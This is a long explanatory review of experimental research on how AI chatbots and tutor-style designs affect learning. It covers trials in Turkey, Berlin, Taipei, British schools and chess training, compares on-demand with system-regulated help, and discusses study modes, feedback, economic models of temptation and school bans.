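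The kind of material being learned doesn't explain the results of other trials well. Barcaui's students took a multiple-choice test on a topic they had read about, and they did worse after using ChatGPT. Dental students in China did better on a test of operating skill, which is highly procedural, although they had instructional videos as well as ChatGPT. Results varied even within programming, with a large loss among experienced programmers learning Trio, no effect among Java students in Munich and possible gains in the two German experiments with Python. The kind of material may affect how easily people can misuse a chatbot, but it can't by itself predict whether they will learn.

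### Study time

AI often lets people finish sooner, so they may study less. Contractor and Reyes prevented this by giving everyone the same 35 minutes in a laboratory with little else to do. They warn that their result does not show that AI will raise learning overall, because students who can choose how long to study may use AI to save time.

Strömberg and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese secondary students who used AI did worse on exams, and that the loss was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI scored the same. Barcaui's ChatGPT users also spent less time studying, about half as long as the other participants, which could explain part of their lower scores.

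The fastest finishers may have been less interested students, who would have done badly anyway. Equal time also does not guarantee equal learning. The programmers who learned Trio with AI worked for nearly as long as those without it but scored much lower. In the Turkish school, all the classes had sessions of the same length. At Nottingham, Franco and colleagues (2026) gave students a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and about 20 minutes of practice. Those with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions and learned no more than those without it. AI can therefore reduce how much students practise even when they spend the same amount of time.

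### How easily people can get a full answer

In the Turkish trial, a student could finish the practice by asking the chatbot for the answer and copying it. The Middlebury students could have ChatGPT write their essay, but it could not give them the answers to a test they had not yet seen. Even those who copied text had some reason to read it, since good test scores could win them money. On this account, chatbot access harms learning when a student can use one message to replace the whole exercise.

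Some evidence goes against the prediction that making full answers harder to get improves learning. Fischer and colleagues (2025) had students in Berlin study economics texts with an AI tutor based on the readings. Students who had the tutor throughout gained 0.34 SD over those with only the text. Students who had to read alone for ten minutes before using the tutor gained 0.13 SD over the text-only group, which could be due to chance. In one of the German Python experiments, students were accidentally unable to copy and paste, and the measured gain was 0.25 SD, compared with 0.42 SD in the other experiment. Neither gain was significant on its own, so the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that blocking copying helped.

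The customer-support assistant offered complete replies, and agents seem to have learned from them. Tsipursky suggests they learned because an agent may revise the suggested reply, see how the customer reacts and then handle another case. A student who copies a solution, in his account, skips that practice. No study has compared the two directly. If he is right, a complete answer is harmful mainly when the user has no reason to read it closely and no chance to use it.

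### What learners ask for

The explanation with the most support is that results depend on whether people use AI to understand something or to avoid doing it. A simple calculation shows how the same chatbot could then raise scores in one class and lower them in another:

average effect = share who seek explanations × their gain − share who seek answers × their loss

Suppose seeking explanations raises unaided scores by 0.3 SD and seeking answers lowers them by 0.3 SD. In a class where 80% of students seek explanations and the rest seek answers, the average effect is +0.18 SD. If only 30% seek explanations, it is −0.12 SD.

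How students used AI differed between trials in the expected direction. By the last session in Turkey, 62% of students' opening messages to the unrestricted chatbot were requests for the answer or repeats of the question. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. At Middlebury, where AI access raised scores, 36% of ChatGPT users had it do at least some of the work, and most of these also asked it to explain things. Each trial used a different measure, and the trials differed in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

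Within trials, people who ask for explanations or hints regularly do better than people who ask for answers, but they may also be more able or more motivated. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that provide better evidence, in which researchers randomly assigned learners to different ways of using the same AI. Because the learners encouraged to use the AI actively were chosen at random, motivation can't explain the difference in scores.

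Four of the six trials found a benefit. In the construction-engineering trial (Hou and colleagues, 2026), students given a structured sequence of prompts scored 0.78 SD higher than those who used the same AI without it. Written guidance raised scores by 0.22 SD in an experiment by Gallegos (2026), and requiring participants to take notes raised them by 0.13 to 0.14 SD in one by Kreijkes and colleagues (2026). Students who used the Turkish tutor, which withheld full solutions, scored 0.18 SD higher than those who used the unrestricted chatbot, but no higher than students with no AI.

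The Java and Esperanto trials found no such benefit. In the Java trial, students with a specially designed tutor learned no more than students with ordinary ChatGPT. In the Esperanto trial, Franco and colleagues gave some ChatGPT users written advice on how to learn with it. The advice led those students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot, but it did not raise their exam scores. Students who stop pasting questions still have to replace the habit with practice that teaches them something.

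## AI tutors that make the learner do the work

Advice on how to use a chatbot does not reliably raise students' scores, so many designers change the chatbot instead. A tutor-style design gives hints, questions and feedback but leaves the student to solve the problem. GPT Tutor, the restricted chatbot in the Turkish trial, is one example. The full design has six steps, but few real tutors include all of them.

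### One equation, two kinds of help

Suppose Priya is learning to solve equations with brackets, and her homework is 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. She pastes it into an unrestricted assistant, which multiplies out the bracket to get 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, subtracts 2x from both sides, adds 12 to both sides and gets x = 17. The solution is correct and clear, and Priya only has to copy it.

A tutor-style design would handle the same equation like this:

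1. Hold the correct solution. The system stores x = 17 and the steps that lead to it, so that it doesn't judge Priya's work against a mistake of its own.
2. Require an attempt. When Priya asks for the answer, the tutor asks her to try first. She writes 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 and gets x = 9.
3. Diagnose the error. Someone who multiplies the x by 3 but forgets to multiply the 4 would get exactly this answer. The rest of her algebra is right, so the tutor can leave it alone.
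4. Give the smallest useful hint. The tutor asks her to work out 3(x − 4) and 3x − 4 when x is 10. She gets 18 and 26, sees that the two can't be equal and corrects her first line. If she were still stuck, the tutor would ask what the 3 multiplies, and only after that show her how to multiply out a different bracket.
5. Withdraw support as she improves. On 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4, the tutor gives no hints and only confirms at the end that x = 7 is right.
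6. Check with an unaided problem. A few days later, Priya solves 4(7 − x) = x + 3 with the tutor switched off. If she gets x = 5, she can probably solve such equations alone.

Priya hands in the same answer either way, but it takes several minutes with the tutor and seconds with the assistant. Each step can also go wrong, and deciding how much a hint should reveal is another case of the assistance dilemma.

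### Trying a problem before the explanation

*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) tested whether learners should try a problem before reading the explanation. About 1,200 adults practised school-level mathematics problems online. Some had to try each problem before they saw the correct answer, while others saw the answer first. Some saw only the answer, and others also read an explanation by OpenAI's GPT-4. Everyone then worked on similar new problems without help.

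People who read explanations did better on the unaided test than people who saw only answers. The benefit was largest for those who had tried the problem first, as research on the generation effect would suggest, but explanations also helped people who read them before trying it.

The kind of explanation may matter too. Jake Hofman, one of the researchers, showed an example in a talk about the experiment. Ordinary GPT-4 gave a correct but obscure formula to memorise, while a version told to act like a human tutor suggested choosing a value for the unspecified number, which made the problem easier. The tutor version did slightly better overall, though the evidence for a difference was weak.

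In another experiment by Kumar and colleagues, some participants read explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers, as a tutor without the correct solution might give. They learned less than people who read correct explanations but more than people who saw only the correct answer. Perhaps an explanation can convey a sound method even when its arithmetic is wrong. A tutor that marks students' work still needs the correct solution, because otherwise it may reject a right answer.

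These experiments were very short. According to EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*, participants in the first one practised on just two problems. Contractor and Reyes point out that the participants also read explanations written in advance and had no chatbot to question. They therefore could not keep asking for answers, as many Turkish students did.

### Finding the mistake and choosing the hint

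A hint helps most when it addresses the student's actual mistake. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) ran a trial in which the AI received information about that mistake in advance. LearnLM is a Google language model adapted for teaching, and Eedi is a mathematics platform used in British schools.

For seven weeks, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools answered multiple-choice questions on Eedi. When a pupil chose a wrong option, LearnLM received the question, the pupil's answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. It was instructed to guide the pupil with short questions and not to reveal the answer.

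The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to written hints, which also addressed the specific mistake, and 74 to live tutoring by chat. They then randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message before it went out and could edit or replace it.

| Pupils who answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
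| Same question, straight after the help | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question on the topic after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row, which covers the next topic, is the best measure of independent skill because pupils answered that question before getting any help with it. LearnLM's lead over written hints was 28 percentage points on the repeated question but only 10 on the next topic, so the repeated question greatly overstates how much live help improved pupils' performance on new material.

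Pupils tutored by LearnLM scored 5.5 points higher on the next topic than pupils tutored by humans, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points lower to 12.4 points higher. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. The true difference could be larger, because several tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning pupils from LearnLM, and they may have used them in their own chats.

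Tutors sent 76% of LearnLM's messages unchanged or after altering only one or two characters. A later review found five factual errors in 3,617 messages. The information LearnLM received probably accounts for much of this accuracy. The people who wrote the questions had already linked each wrong answer to a misconception, so they had done much of the diagnosis before the pupil arrived. The LearnLM team warns that the trial provides little evidence about subjects such as history and literature, where questions rarely have a fixed set of wrong answers.

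LearnLM was less good at stopping at the right point. About 44% of the tutors' edits changed the pace of the conversation, usually to avoid exasperating pupils. Some pupils had found the answer and wanted to move on, but LearnLM kept prompting them to explain it. Without a tutor supervising, more of those pupils might have given up, so the results don't measure how well LearnLM would work alone.

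Asking students to explain their reasoning also uses time they could spend on problems. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave 92 people an hour to practise calculus. One group explained its reasoning in its own words and received AI feedback, another chose explanations from a menu, and a third gave no explanations. All three groups improved, and their test scores afterwards did not differ significantly.

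The group with AI feedback wrote better explanations, by 11.9 percentage points, on problems that did not give enough information to solve. Chen (2026), a summary of the lead author's dissertation, calls this a significant gain in transfer, which seems to overstate an improvement in explanations on one type of problem. It also reports that this group needed 3.5 times fewer practice problems. If so, explaining a few problems may have taught people about as much as solving many.

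### Choosing the next problem

To know when to withdraw support, a tutor has to estimate what the student can do. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that uses such an estimate to choose practice problems (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*). Two of them, Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, also worked on the Turkish trial.

Students at ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month Python programming course. All had the same chatbot, which withheld answers until they had shown substantial effort, and they had to solve each problem before moving on. Half got their problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose each problem from four levels of difficulty.

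Older tutoring software often estimates skill from whether answers are right or wrong. That works poorly for programming, because students rarely succeed on the first try and often fail just because of a typo. Chung and colleagues used a language model to count a student's serious attempts and to classify whether the student had asked the chatbot for help understanding or only for answers.

The algorithm keeps many guesses about each student's starting level, learning speed and highest attainable level, and gives more weight to guesses that fit what the student does. In a simplified example with invented numbers, it begins by thinking a student equally likely to be a fast or a slow learner. Fast learners need five serious attempts at this kind of problem 10% of the time, and slow learners 40% of the time. If the student needs five attempts, then:

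chance of being a slow learner = (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8

The algorithm then simulates many possible sequences of problems and picks the one that should build the most skill. It gives the student only the first problem in that sequence, then uses the result to update its estimates and plan again.

Students took a written final exam without devices. Those given adaptive problems scored 0.15 SD higher, with a margin of error from about 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The results cover 770 of the 1,047 students who joined. The researchers excluded the rest for reasons such as dropping out or suspected cheating, but the two groups lost similar numbers.

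Both groups completed about the same number of problems. In a statistical analysis, extra time on the platform and extra attempts at each problem accounted for nearly all of the gain. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not assign study time at random. If it is right, the algorithm helped mainly by keeping students working on problems they might otherwise have rushed.

The exam is better evidence of lasting skill than a test given minutes after practice, because students had probably learned some of the material months earlier. But both groups had the same chatbot, so the trial can't show whether students learned more than they would have without AI.

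### Whole lessons

Other trials test a complete tutor or programme, so they can't show which part of the design made the difference. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with Harvard physics classes that used active learning, in which students solve and discuss problems instead of only listening. The two lessons covered surface tension and fluid flow, and each student took one in class and the other at home with the tutor.

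According to an account quoted by the education technology writer Stephen Downes, students learned a lot more from the AI tutor in both lessons. Every student had both kinds of lesson, so differences between students can't easily explain the result. The AI tutor was also compared with strong teaching. Miller told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the finding was "shocking" because the course was already very well taught.

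However, the AI lesson and the class differed in more than who taught them, because students took the AI lesson at home and, as Contractor and Reyes note, could choose how much time to spend on it. One lesson also can't show whether students would still use the tutor well once the novelty wore off. The researchers suggest using AI to introduce new material, which would leave class time for harder problems and group work.

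In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) studied an after-school programme in Nigeria in which first-year senior secondary students used Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot built on GPT-4, to learn English. Teachers guided the 12 sessions, which took place over six weeks.

De Simone and colleagues report a gain of 0.31 SD. Contractor and Reyes give smaller figures, 0.24 and 0.21 SD, in their pool of trials. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran De Simone and colleagues' analysis for the World Bank and reproduced every result in the paper. Their check confirms the calculations but can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the teachers and the extra classes.

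Converting the 0.31 SD gain into years makes it sound larger. *AI seen reducing students' two-year work to six weeks*, by Jaiyeola, reports that the study equated the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of regular schooling. Such conversions divide the effect by the amount students normally gain in a year. Chung and colleagues cite an international benchmark of 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year, which would make 0.31 SD equal to 1.5 to 2 years. They also cite 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year for stronger school systems, which would make it 1 to 1.5 years.

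*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutors that were ordinary language models with only brief instructions for planning a lesson, making practice problems and tutoring. The 2,383 participants, mostly aged 18 to 23, took a test modelled on the GRE, an American admissions exam for graduate schools. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call or watching unrelated educational videos, and took a second test without help.

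People with AI tutors gained 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or between one and two more correct answers out of 27. They gained 0.6 points less than people with human tutors, with a 90% interval from 2.2 points less to 1.0 more. The researchers had set 4.1 points as the largest difference they would count as equivalent. This limit is generous, at about two-thirds of the gain over the videos, but the interval lies well inside it. Separate analyses established equivalence for the mathematics questions but not for the verbal ones.

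Northcutt and colleagues also scored the conversations for recommended teaching methods, such as asking students to explain or letting them try before showing a solution. Some models that scored poorly still produced gains as large as human tutors did. The researchers suspect that fast replies kept people practising, though their data fit this explanation only for mathematics.

These results are a reason to doubt that every tutor needs all six steps. But the participants had no homework to hand in, so they had little to gain from having the chatbot solve problems for them. Restrictions on full answers may matter more when a student has a deadline.

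The table compares the six trials.

| Trial | Learners | Length | Compared with | Difference on unaided questions | When tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | Harvard physics students | One lesson | Active-learning class | AI tutor ahead in both lessons | After the lesson |
| Kumar and colleagues | About 1,200 adults | Two problems | Correct answers only | Explanations ahead, most of all after an attempt | Straight after practice |
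| LearnLM team | 165 pupils | Seven weeks | Written hints; human tutors | +10 points; +5.5 points | Start of the next topic |
| Chung and colleagues | 770 students | Five months | Same chatbot, fixed problems | +0.15 SD | End of the course |
| De Simone and colleagues | 759 students | Six weeks | Students without the programme | +0.31 SD, or 0.21 to 0.24 SD in the later pool | End of the programme |
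| Northcutt and colleagues | 2,383 adults | One hour | Human tutors; unrelated videos | −0.6 points; +6.2 points | Straight after tutoring |

### No harm, as good as a teacher, or better than practising alone

People cite these trials as evidence that AI tutors "work". That can mean that a tutor does no harm, that it teaches as well as a person, or that it teaches more than practice without AI. Each claim needs a different comparison group, and most of the trials have only one or two of these groups.

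The best evidence that a tutor-style design can prevent harm is still the Turkish trial, where the unrestricted chatbot lowered exam scores but GPT Tutor did not detectably lower them. In the Java trial in Munich, ordinary ChatGPT did no detectable harm, so the trial could not show whether the tutor prevents harm. Neither trial can rule out a small loss from the tutor itself.

Other trials compare AI tutors with human teaching, with encouraging results. AI tutors did better than Harvard's physics classes and about as well as human tutors on GRE mathematics. LearnLM, with a person checking its messages, did at least as well as human tutors. In surgical training, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pooled four studies with 268 participants. It found slightly better skill ratings after AI tutoring than after expert teaching, but rated the certainty of the evidence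 as low.

Northcutt and colleagues cite reviews which found that some tutoring software had already matched human tutors before chatbots existed. Chatbots may make such tutoring cheaper and extend it to more subjects. The cheapest model in *StudentBench* cost about 7 cents a session, compared with an assumed $75 an hour for a human tutor.

There is less evidence that AI tutors are better than practising without AI. Kumar and colleagues found that AI explanations did better than an answer key, but a textbook with good worked solutions might have too. No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* argues that an AI tutor has to improve on textbooks and older tutoring software, which make almost no errors. Chen and colleagues found no clear advantage for AI feedback over ordinary calculus practice on the main test.

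*StudentBench* had no group that practised GRE problems alone, as its authors acknowledge. Its comparison with unrelated videos therefore combines two effects:

gain over unrelated videos = gain from an hour of practice + extra gain from the tutor

If an hour of practice alone would have raised scores by 5 points, the tutor would account for only about 1 of the 6.2 points, compared with about 5 if practice alone would have raised them by 1. The Nigerian result has the same problem, because extra English classes without a chatbot might also have raised scores.

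### Getting round the tutor, and giving up

Withholding an answer makes a student do the work only if the student doesn't get it elsewhere. Priya could paste her equation into another chatbot and then type x = 17 into the tutor, which would record a success. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites research on users who get around restrictions this way.

Trials can make copying answers harder than it would be at home. The British pupils used Eedi in class while human tutors were on call. The Taipei platform blocked copying and pasting, and *StudentBench* excluded people who often switched browser tabs. These precautions make the trials more reliable tests of the tutors, but students working unsupervised may benefit less. A final problem without any help would expose copied answers, provided students could not use a chatbot for it too.

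Students may also give up when a tutor withholds an answer. The tutors who supervised LearnLM saw some pupils become so frustrated by its questions that they lost all interest in the problem. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system. A worked example might help more when a student can't take the first step.

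The Taipei results suggest that withholding answers doesn't have to fail beginners. All the students had a chatbot that required effort before it helped, and beginners gained the most from problems chosen to match their level. A suitable problem may make it easier for a beginner to accept that the tutor won't solve it. But the trial had no chatbot that gave answers freely, so it can't show whether withholding them discouraged anyone. It also left out students who had dropped out, who may have been the most discouraged.

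Most of the trials also followed people for too short a time to show whether they kept their skills. *StudentBench* tested people straight after an hour of tutoring. *StudentBench* says that longer studies cost more and that new models may make the tested ones obsolete before the results appear. But delayed tests are still needed even when newer models come out.

### Study modes

The large AI companies now offer tutor-style versions of their chatbots. *Designing Against Deskilling* lists ChatGPT Study Mode from OpenAI, Gemini Guided Learning from Google and Claude Learning Mode from Anthropic. All three emphasise asking guiding questions and supporting the student's own reasoning.

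Tutoring is harder for a general study mode than it was for LearnLM on Eedi. A study mode may have to solve whatever problem the student pastes in, and it isn't given the misconception behind a wrong answer. The student can also ask an ordinary chatbot the same question instead.

The trials closest to these products tested AI together with a teacher or tutor. In Sierra Leone, teachers used a guided-learning version of Gemini in mathematics lessons, whereas a student using a study mode at home has no teacher to plan the work. Google has built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its Gemini models since the British trial, but that trial tested an older model with a human tutor approving each message, and Google and Eedi ran it themselves.

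The LearnLM team cites independent reviews of all three study modes, published by *Mashable* in September 2025, to support its view that AI systems still struggle to judge when to push a student and when to ease off. A reviewer can notice in an afternoon that a tutor is tiresome, but finding out what students can later do without it requires a removal test.

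## Who decides when help is given

Even good hints from a tutor can do harm if students ask for them too early or too often. Learners can call up on-demand help at any time, whereas with system-regulated help, the system controls when help is given and how much. Ordinary chatbots give help on demand, so learners have to decide at every difficulty whether to keep trying or ask for help.

### A button that shows the best move

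Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a 12-week trial of on-demand help for chess players (*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*, 2025). Glessmer (2026) writes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that the 216 participants belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year. About half were 18 or younger. Their coaches reminded them to practise, and they could earn $10 plus bonuses of up to $150.

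*AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a platform on which everyone played against a chess program set to their level. At important moments, an alert told the player that there was a best move to find, without revealing it. After the player moved, the program either confirmed the choice or showed the move they had missed and explained it. Half the players had only these automatic tips, while the other half also had a button that revealed the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

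Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players with only the automatic tips improved their performance by 64%, and those with the button by 30%. The button group played better in training games at first. They pressed the button about 5 times a game in the first week and 11 times by week 12, or once every three or four moves. The group without the button improved steadily and eventually caught up in training games. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the difference in unaided performance remained when the researchers retested players weeks after the training ended.

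The players knew they were overusing the button. One said in an interview that using it "won't win me games against humans later on". Many said pressing it made training less rewarding, and the button group played 24% fewer training games. When the researchers asked them about a hypothetical future course, 40% chose no tips, the most common choice.

Players with the button therefore practiced less, because they played fewer games and thought less during the games they played. Poulidis attributes the loss to requests for help in positions that were hard for the player but manageable. Requests in very easy or far too difficult positions made little difference. Players chose when to press the button, so the evidence for this finding is weaker than for the overall comparison. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial lost less from having the button, but stronger players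 lost about as much as weaker ones.

The button gave its users extra help that was also more complete, so the trial can't separate the effect of controlling the help from the effect of getting more of it. If the platform had revealed the best move automatically 11 times a game, players might have learned just as little. Some reports misdescribe the comparison, including PYMNTS's *Wharton Study Finds Structured AI Improves Learning More Than On-Demand Help*, which claims that both groups had the same overall amount of AI help and differed only in when they could get it.

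The trial also had no randomly assigned group without AI. Glessmer reports that both groups gained more than club players outside the study, who did not use the platform, but those players may have differed in other ways, such as how much they wanted to improve. The trial is good evidence that adding the button reduced learning, but it doesn't show that players with the button learned less than they would have by practising without AI.

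### Why learners ask for too much help

One reason is that following a clear explanation feels like understanding. Priya could follow every line of a chatbot's solution to 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 without noticing that she would not have known how to start. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites Koriat and Bjork (2005) on this illusion, in which learners who study with support overestimate how well they will do without it. The Turkish students who used the unrestricted chatbot likewise thought they had learned as much as the control group.

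The chess players did not have this illusion, so it can't be the whole explanation. They had to choose between a better move in the current game and better play in later games against people. Each press of the button did very little harm by itself, so one more was easy to justify. Hamsa Bastani compares the button to a jar of cookies in the kitchen, from which someone means to eat one but eats more.

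The right remedy for overusing help may depend on whether people realise they are doing it. Those who overestimate what they have learned may change their behaviour after a test that shows how much they have learned, but those who already know they are overusing help may need it to be harder to get.

### How an unused option can leave someone worse off

Economists usually assume that an extra option can't hurt anyone, because a person can ignore it. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, show how AI can be an exception for people who find it costly to resist an immediate reward. Their model follows a junior researcher who makes a series of choices:

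1. In each period, she picks a short project, which pays 1 now if it succeeds, or a long project, which pays more but only in the next period.
2. She either does the project alone or hands it to AI. While she is unskilled, AI is more likely to succeed than she is.
3. If she works alone, she can become skilled by the next period, and will then always succeed. If she uses AI, she stays unskilled.
4. Whenever she passes up an immediate reward, she pays a self-control cost, which rises with the square of the amount she passes up.

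The value of each choice in the current period is:

value = expected reward now + expected later reward − α × (largest expected reward available now − expected reward now)²

Here α measures how hard she finds it to resist temptation, and the later reward is discounted to its value to her today. The largest reward available now affects her even if she doesn't take it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unskilled researcher succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% of the time with AI, that success on the long project is worth 2, and that α is 1. Her expected later reward from doing the long project alone is 0.4 × 2, or 0.8. Without AI, she could expect at most 0.4 now, from the short project. Resisting it subtracts 0.4², or 0.16, so the long project is worth 0.64. With AI, she could expect 0.8 now. Resisting that subtracts 0.8², or 0.64, so doing the long project alone is worth only 0.16.

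| What she does while unskilled | Value if there is no AI | Value if AI is available |
|---|---|---|
| Short project alone | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Long project alone | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Short project with AI | – | 0.80 |
| Long project with AI | – | 0.96 |

In this example, a skilled researcher gets 1 in every period. A researcher who is patient enough will therefore work alone for one period to become skilled, even though she would get more at first by using AI. But she now gets 0.24 from that period instead of 0.64, so the AI leaves her 0.40 worse off without her ever using it. It also changes which project she chooses, because the short one is now the better one to do alone. Fudenberg and Levine call this switch "reversal".

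A less patient researcher hands the long project to AI every time and never becomes skilled, a pattern called "blowing off". If she cares mostly about the present, she is better off by her own standards than without AI. An impatient researcher with a stronger self-control problem (α = 2) gives up the long project altogether and has AI do the short one.

The model can also produce the opposite result. A skilled researcher faces temptation because she can always collect a reward of 1 immediately. If the long project is worth 5 and α is 5, then without AI, staying unskilled is worth 1.2 a period and being skilled is worth 1, so she doesn't learn. With AI, she faces temptation when unskilled too, and the value of staying unskilled falls to 0.8. A patient researcher then becomes skilled, but is worse off than she was without AI.

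These results depend on the model's assumptions. If the self-control cost rose in proportion to the reward passed up, AI would lower the value of both solo projects equally and reversal could not happen, though an unused AI could still make her worse off. The basic model assumes that people learn nothing while using AI, which the Middlebury trial contradicts. It also assumes that a skilled person does better than AI. As AI improves, skilled people will outperform it on fewer tasks, so under the model people will have less reason to learn them.

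The chess trial did not test the model, but some of its results are consistent with it. The button made training less rewarding, and many players said they would prefer no tips, perhaps to remove a temptation. But choosing no tips would also have removed the automatic alerts, so some of these players may have disliked being interrupted.

### Feedback and prices

Designers can try to change what learners ask for without removing any of the help available. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports an experiment from August 2026 in which 704 adults in Britain practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-problem test alone. Most had an AI assistant that explained how to approach a problem but gave the complete answer only when they explicitly asked.

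After each problem, some participants read a short message about how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their own practice and what to watch for next. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no AI or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value. Another group received both the messages and the points.

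| How people practised | Problems on which they asked for the complete answer | Correct on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for using less help | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Access to AI alone had no significant effect on test performance (odds ratio 0.80, where 1 means no difference; 95% interval 0.42 to 1.51). The interval is wide enough to include a sizeable loss or gain. The assistant gave help only when asked, which may have helped, since fewer than 40% of people in the AI-only group ever requested a complete answer. In the earlier fraction experiment with GPT-5, most AI users said they had mainly asked for answers.

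To measure the effect of feedback, the researchers compared everyone who received it with everyone else who had AI. Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of a correct answer on the test (1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). The second result is statistically significant only because they used a one-sided test, which checks for an effect only in the predicted direction. Even if the improvement is real, people who had feedback scored only about as well as those who had practised without AI.

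Feedback seems to have worked by interrupting the habit of asking for complete answers. People who received it were about as likely as the AI-only group to ask for at least one complete answer. But after doing so, they asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without feedback. Feedback did not make people better at predicting their test scores, so the messages may have worked as reminders rather than by correcting people's overestimates of how much they understood.

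The points did not significantly reduce requests for complete answers or improve test scores. People in the points-only group asked for help on 23% fewer problems than those with AI only, but when they did ask, they still asked for the complete answer 63% of the time. Tying points to help requests can discourage useful questions along with harmful ones.

In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, participants earned 15 cents for each puzzle they solved during practice, and those with AI paid either 1.5 or 2.7 cents per hint to learn the position of one object. The cheap-hint group requested 6.67 hints on average and the expensive-hint group requested 3.33, though the evidence for this difference is weak. All the groups were about equally accurate on the final test, but the cheap-hint group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for the expensive-hint group and 92 for people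 who had no AI.

Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help gained more skill. Once the analysis accounted for that time and for initial ability, the number of requests made no clear difference. People chose when to ask, so those who waited longer may have been more interested in the puzzles. Still, the result suggests that asking for help after a serious attempt may do little harm, even for someone who asks often.

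### The case for letting learners choose

The best evidence for letting learners choose when to get help comes from the Berlin economics trial, reported in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025). Only the students who had the AI tutor from the start clearly did better than those with just the text. Fischer, Rau and Rilke had predicted that students would learn more if they had to read alone for ten minutes first.

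According to the paper's summary, unrestricted access did "significantly" better than delayed access, but the evidence for that is marginal (p = 0.066). The delayed group also had the tutor for only 15 of the 25 minutes of study time, so it is unclear from this trial whether the wait or the shorter time with the tutor reduced the benefit.

Students who had the tutor from the start used it little at first and more as they read on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of long messages as soon as they could, which Fischer and colleagues think disrupted their reading. A student confused in the second minute may gain more from an answer then than eight minutes later, and only the student knows when the confusion starts.

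The chess players could use the button to win the game they were playing, whereas the Berlin students had no exercise that the tutor could complete for them. This may explain much of the difference between the trials' results.

The Berlin students who benefited were mainly those who had started with less knowledge and those who said they were less prone to procrastination and distraction. In chess, having the button hurt the most motivated players less than the others, but it still hurt them. A rule strict enough to protect the learners with the least self-control may therefore take useful help away from others.

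Letting learners choose when to get help can also be better than giving it unasked. Wu and colleagues cite research suggesting that people rely on AI less when they have to request its advice. Some people also don't want the skill. An adult who needs to add fractions once, to adjust a recipe, loses little by asking for the answer. The argument for overriding a learner's choice is strongest when the learner wants to become competent but keeps acting against that goal, as many of the chess players did.

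### Delays, limits and bans

Knowledge at Wharton suggests making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting how many they can request in a session. The chess trial tested neither. The Berlin result is evidence against locking the tutor for a fixed period at the start, but a short wait after each request differs because it keeps help available throughout and gives the learner a reason to try first. In the picture-copying experiments, a delay of only two seconds made people look back less and remember more.

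Limiting requests for help might work well in chess, because a player with three requests would probably save them for the hardest positions, where help seems to do the least harm. But beginners might use theirs early and then be stuck. A limit of three requests would also do little on a three-problem homework assignment if each request produced a complete solution.

System-regulated help removes the need for self-control, but the system has to step in at the right moments. That is relatively easy in chess, where a program can identify the best move and calculate how much it matters. It is much harder in an essay, where there may be many good next sentences and the program can't predict what the student is about to think of. Poor timing could interrupt useful effort or leave a student stuck. The alerts in the chess trial avoided some of this risk because they showed players where to look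 but let them find the move themselves.

Feedback is the least restrictive remedy. It can be added to an ordinary chatbot, and learners can ignore it when they only want to get a task done. Being easy to ignore is also its weakness. The chess players already knew what the feedback would have told them, and they kept pressing the button. The fraction experiment lasted only one session, and people may start to ignore such messages after reading a few hundred.

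Some authorities have chosen bans. Nautilus reports that in September 2026, New York City's schools barred about 600,000 students, from pre-kindergarten to eighth grade (about age 13 or 14), from using AI. The schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, argued that children learn best by struggling with hard problems, getting them wrong and trying again, and that no chatbot can replicate this.

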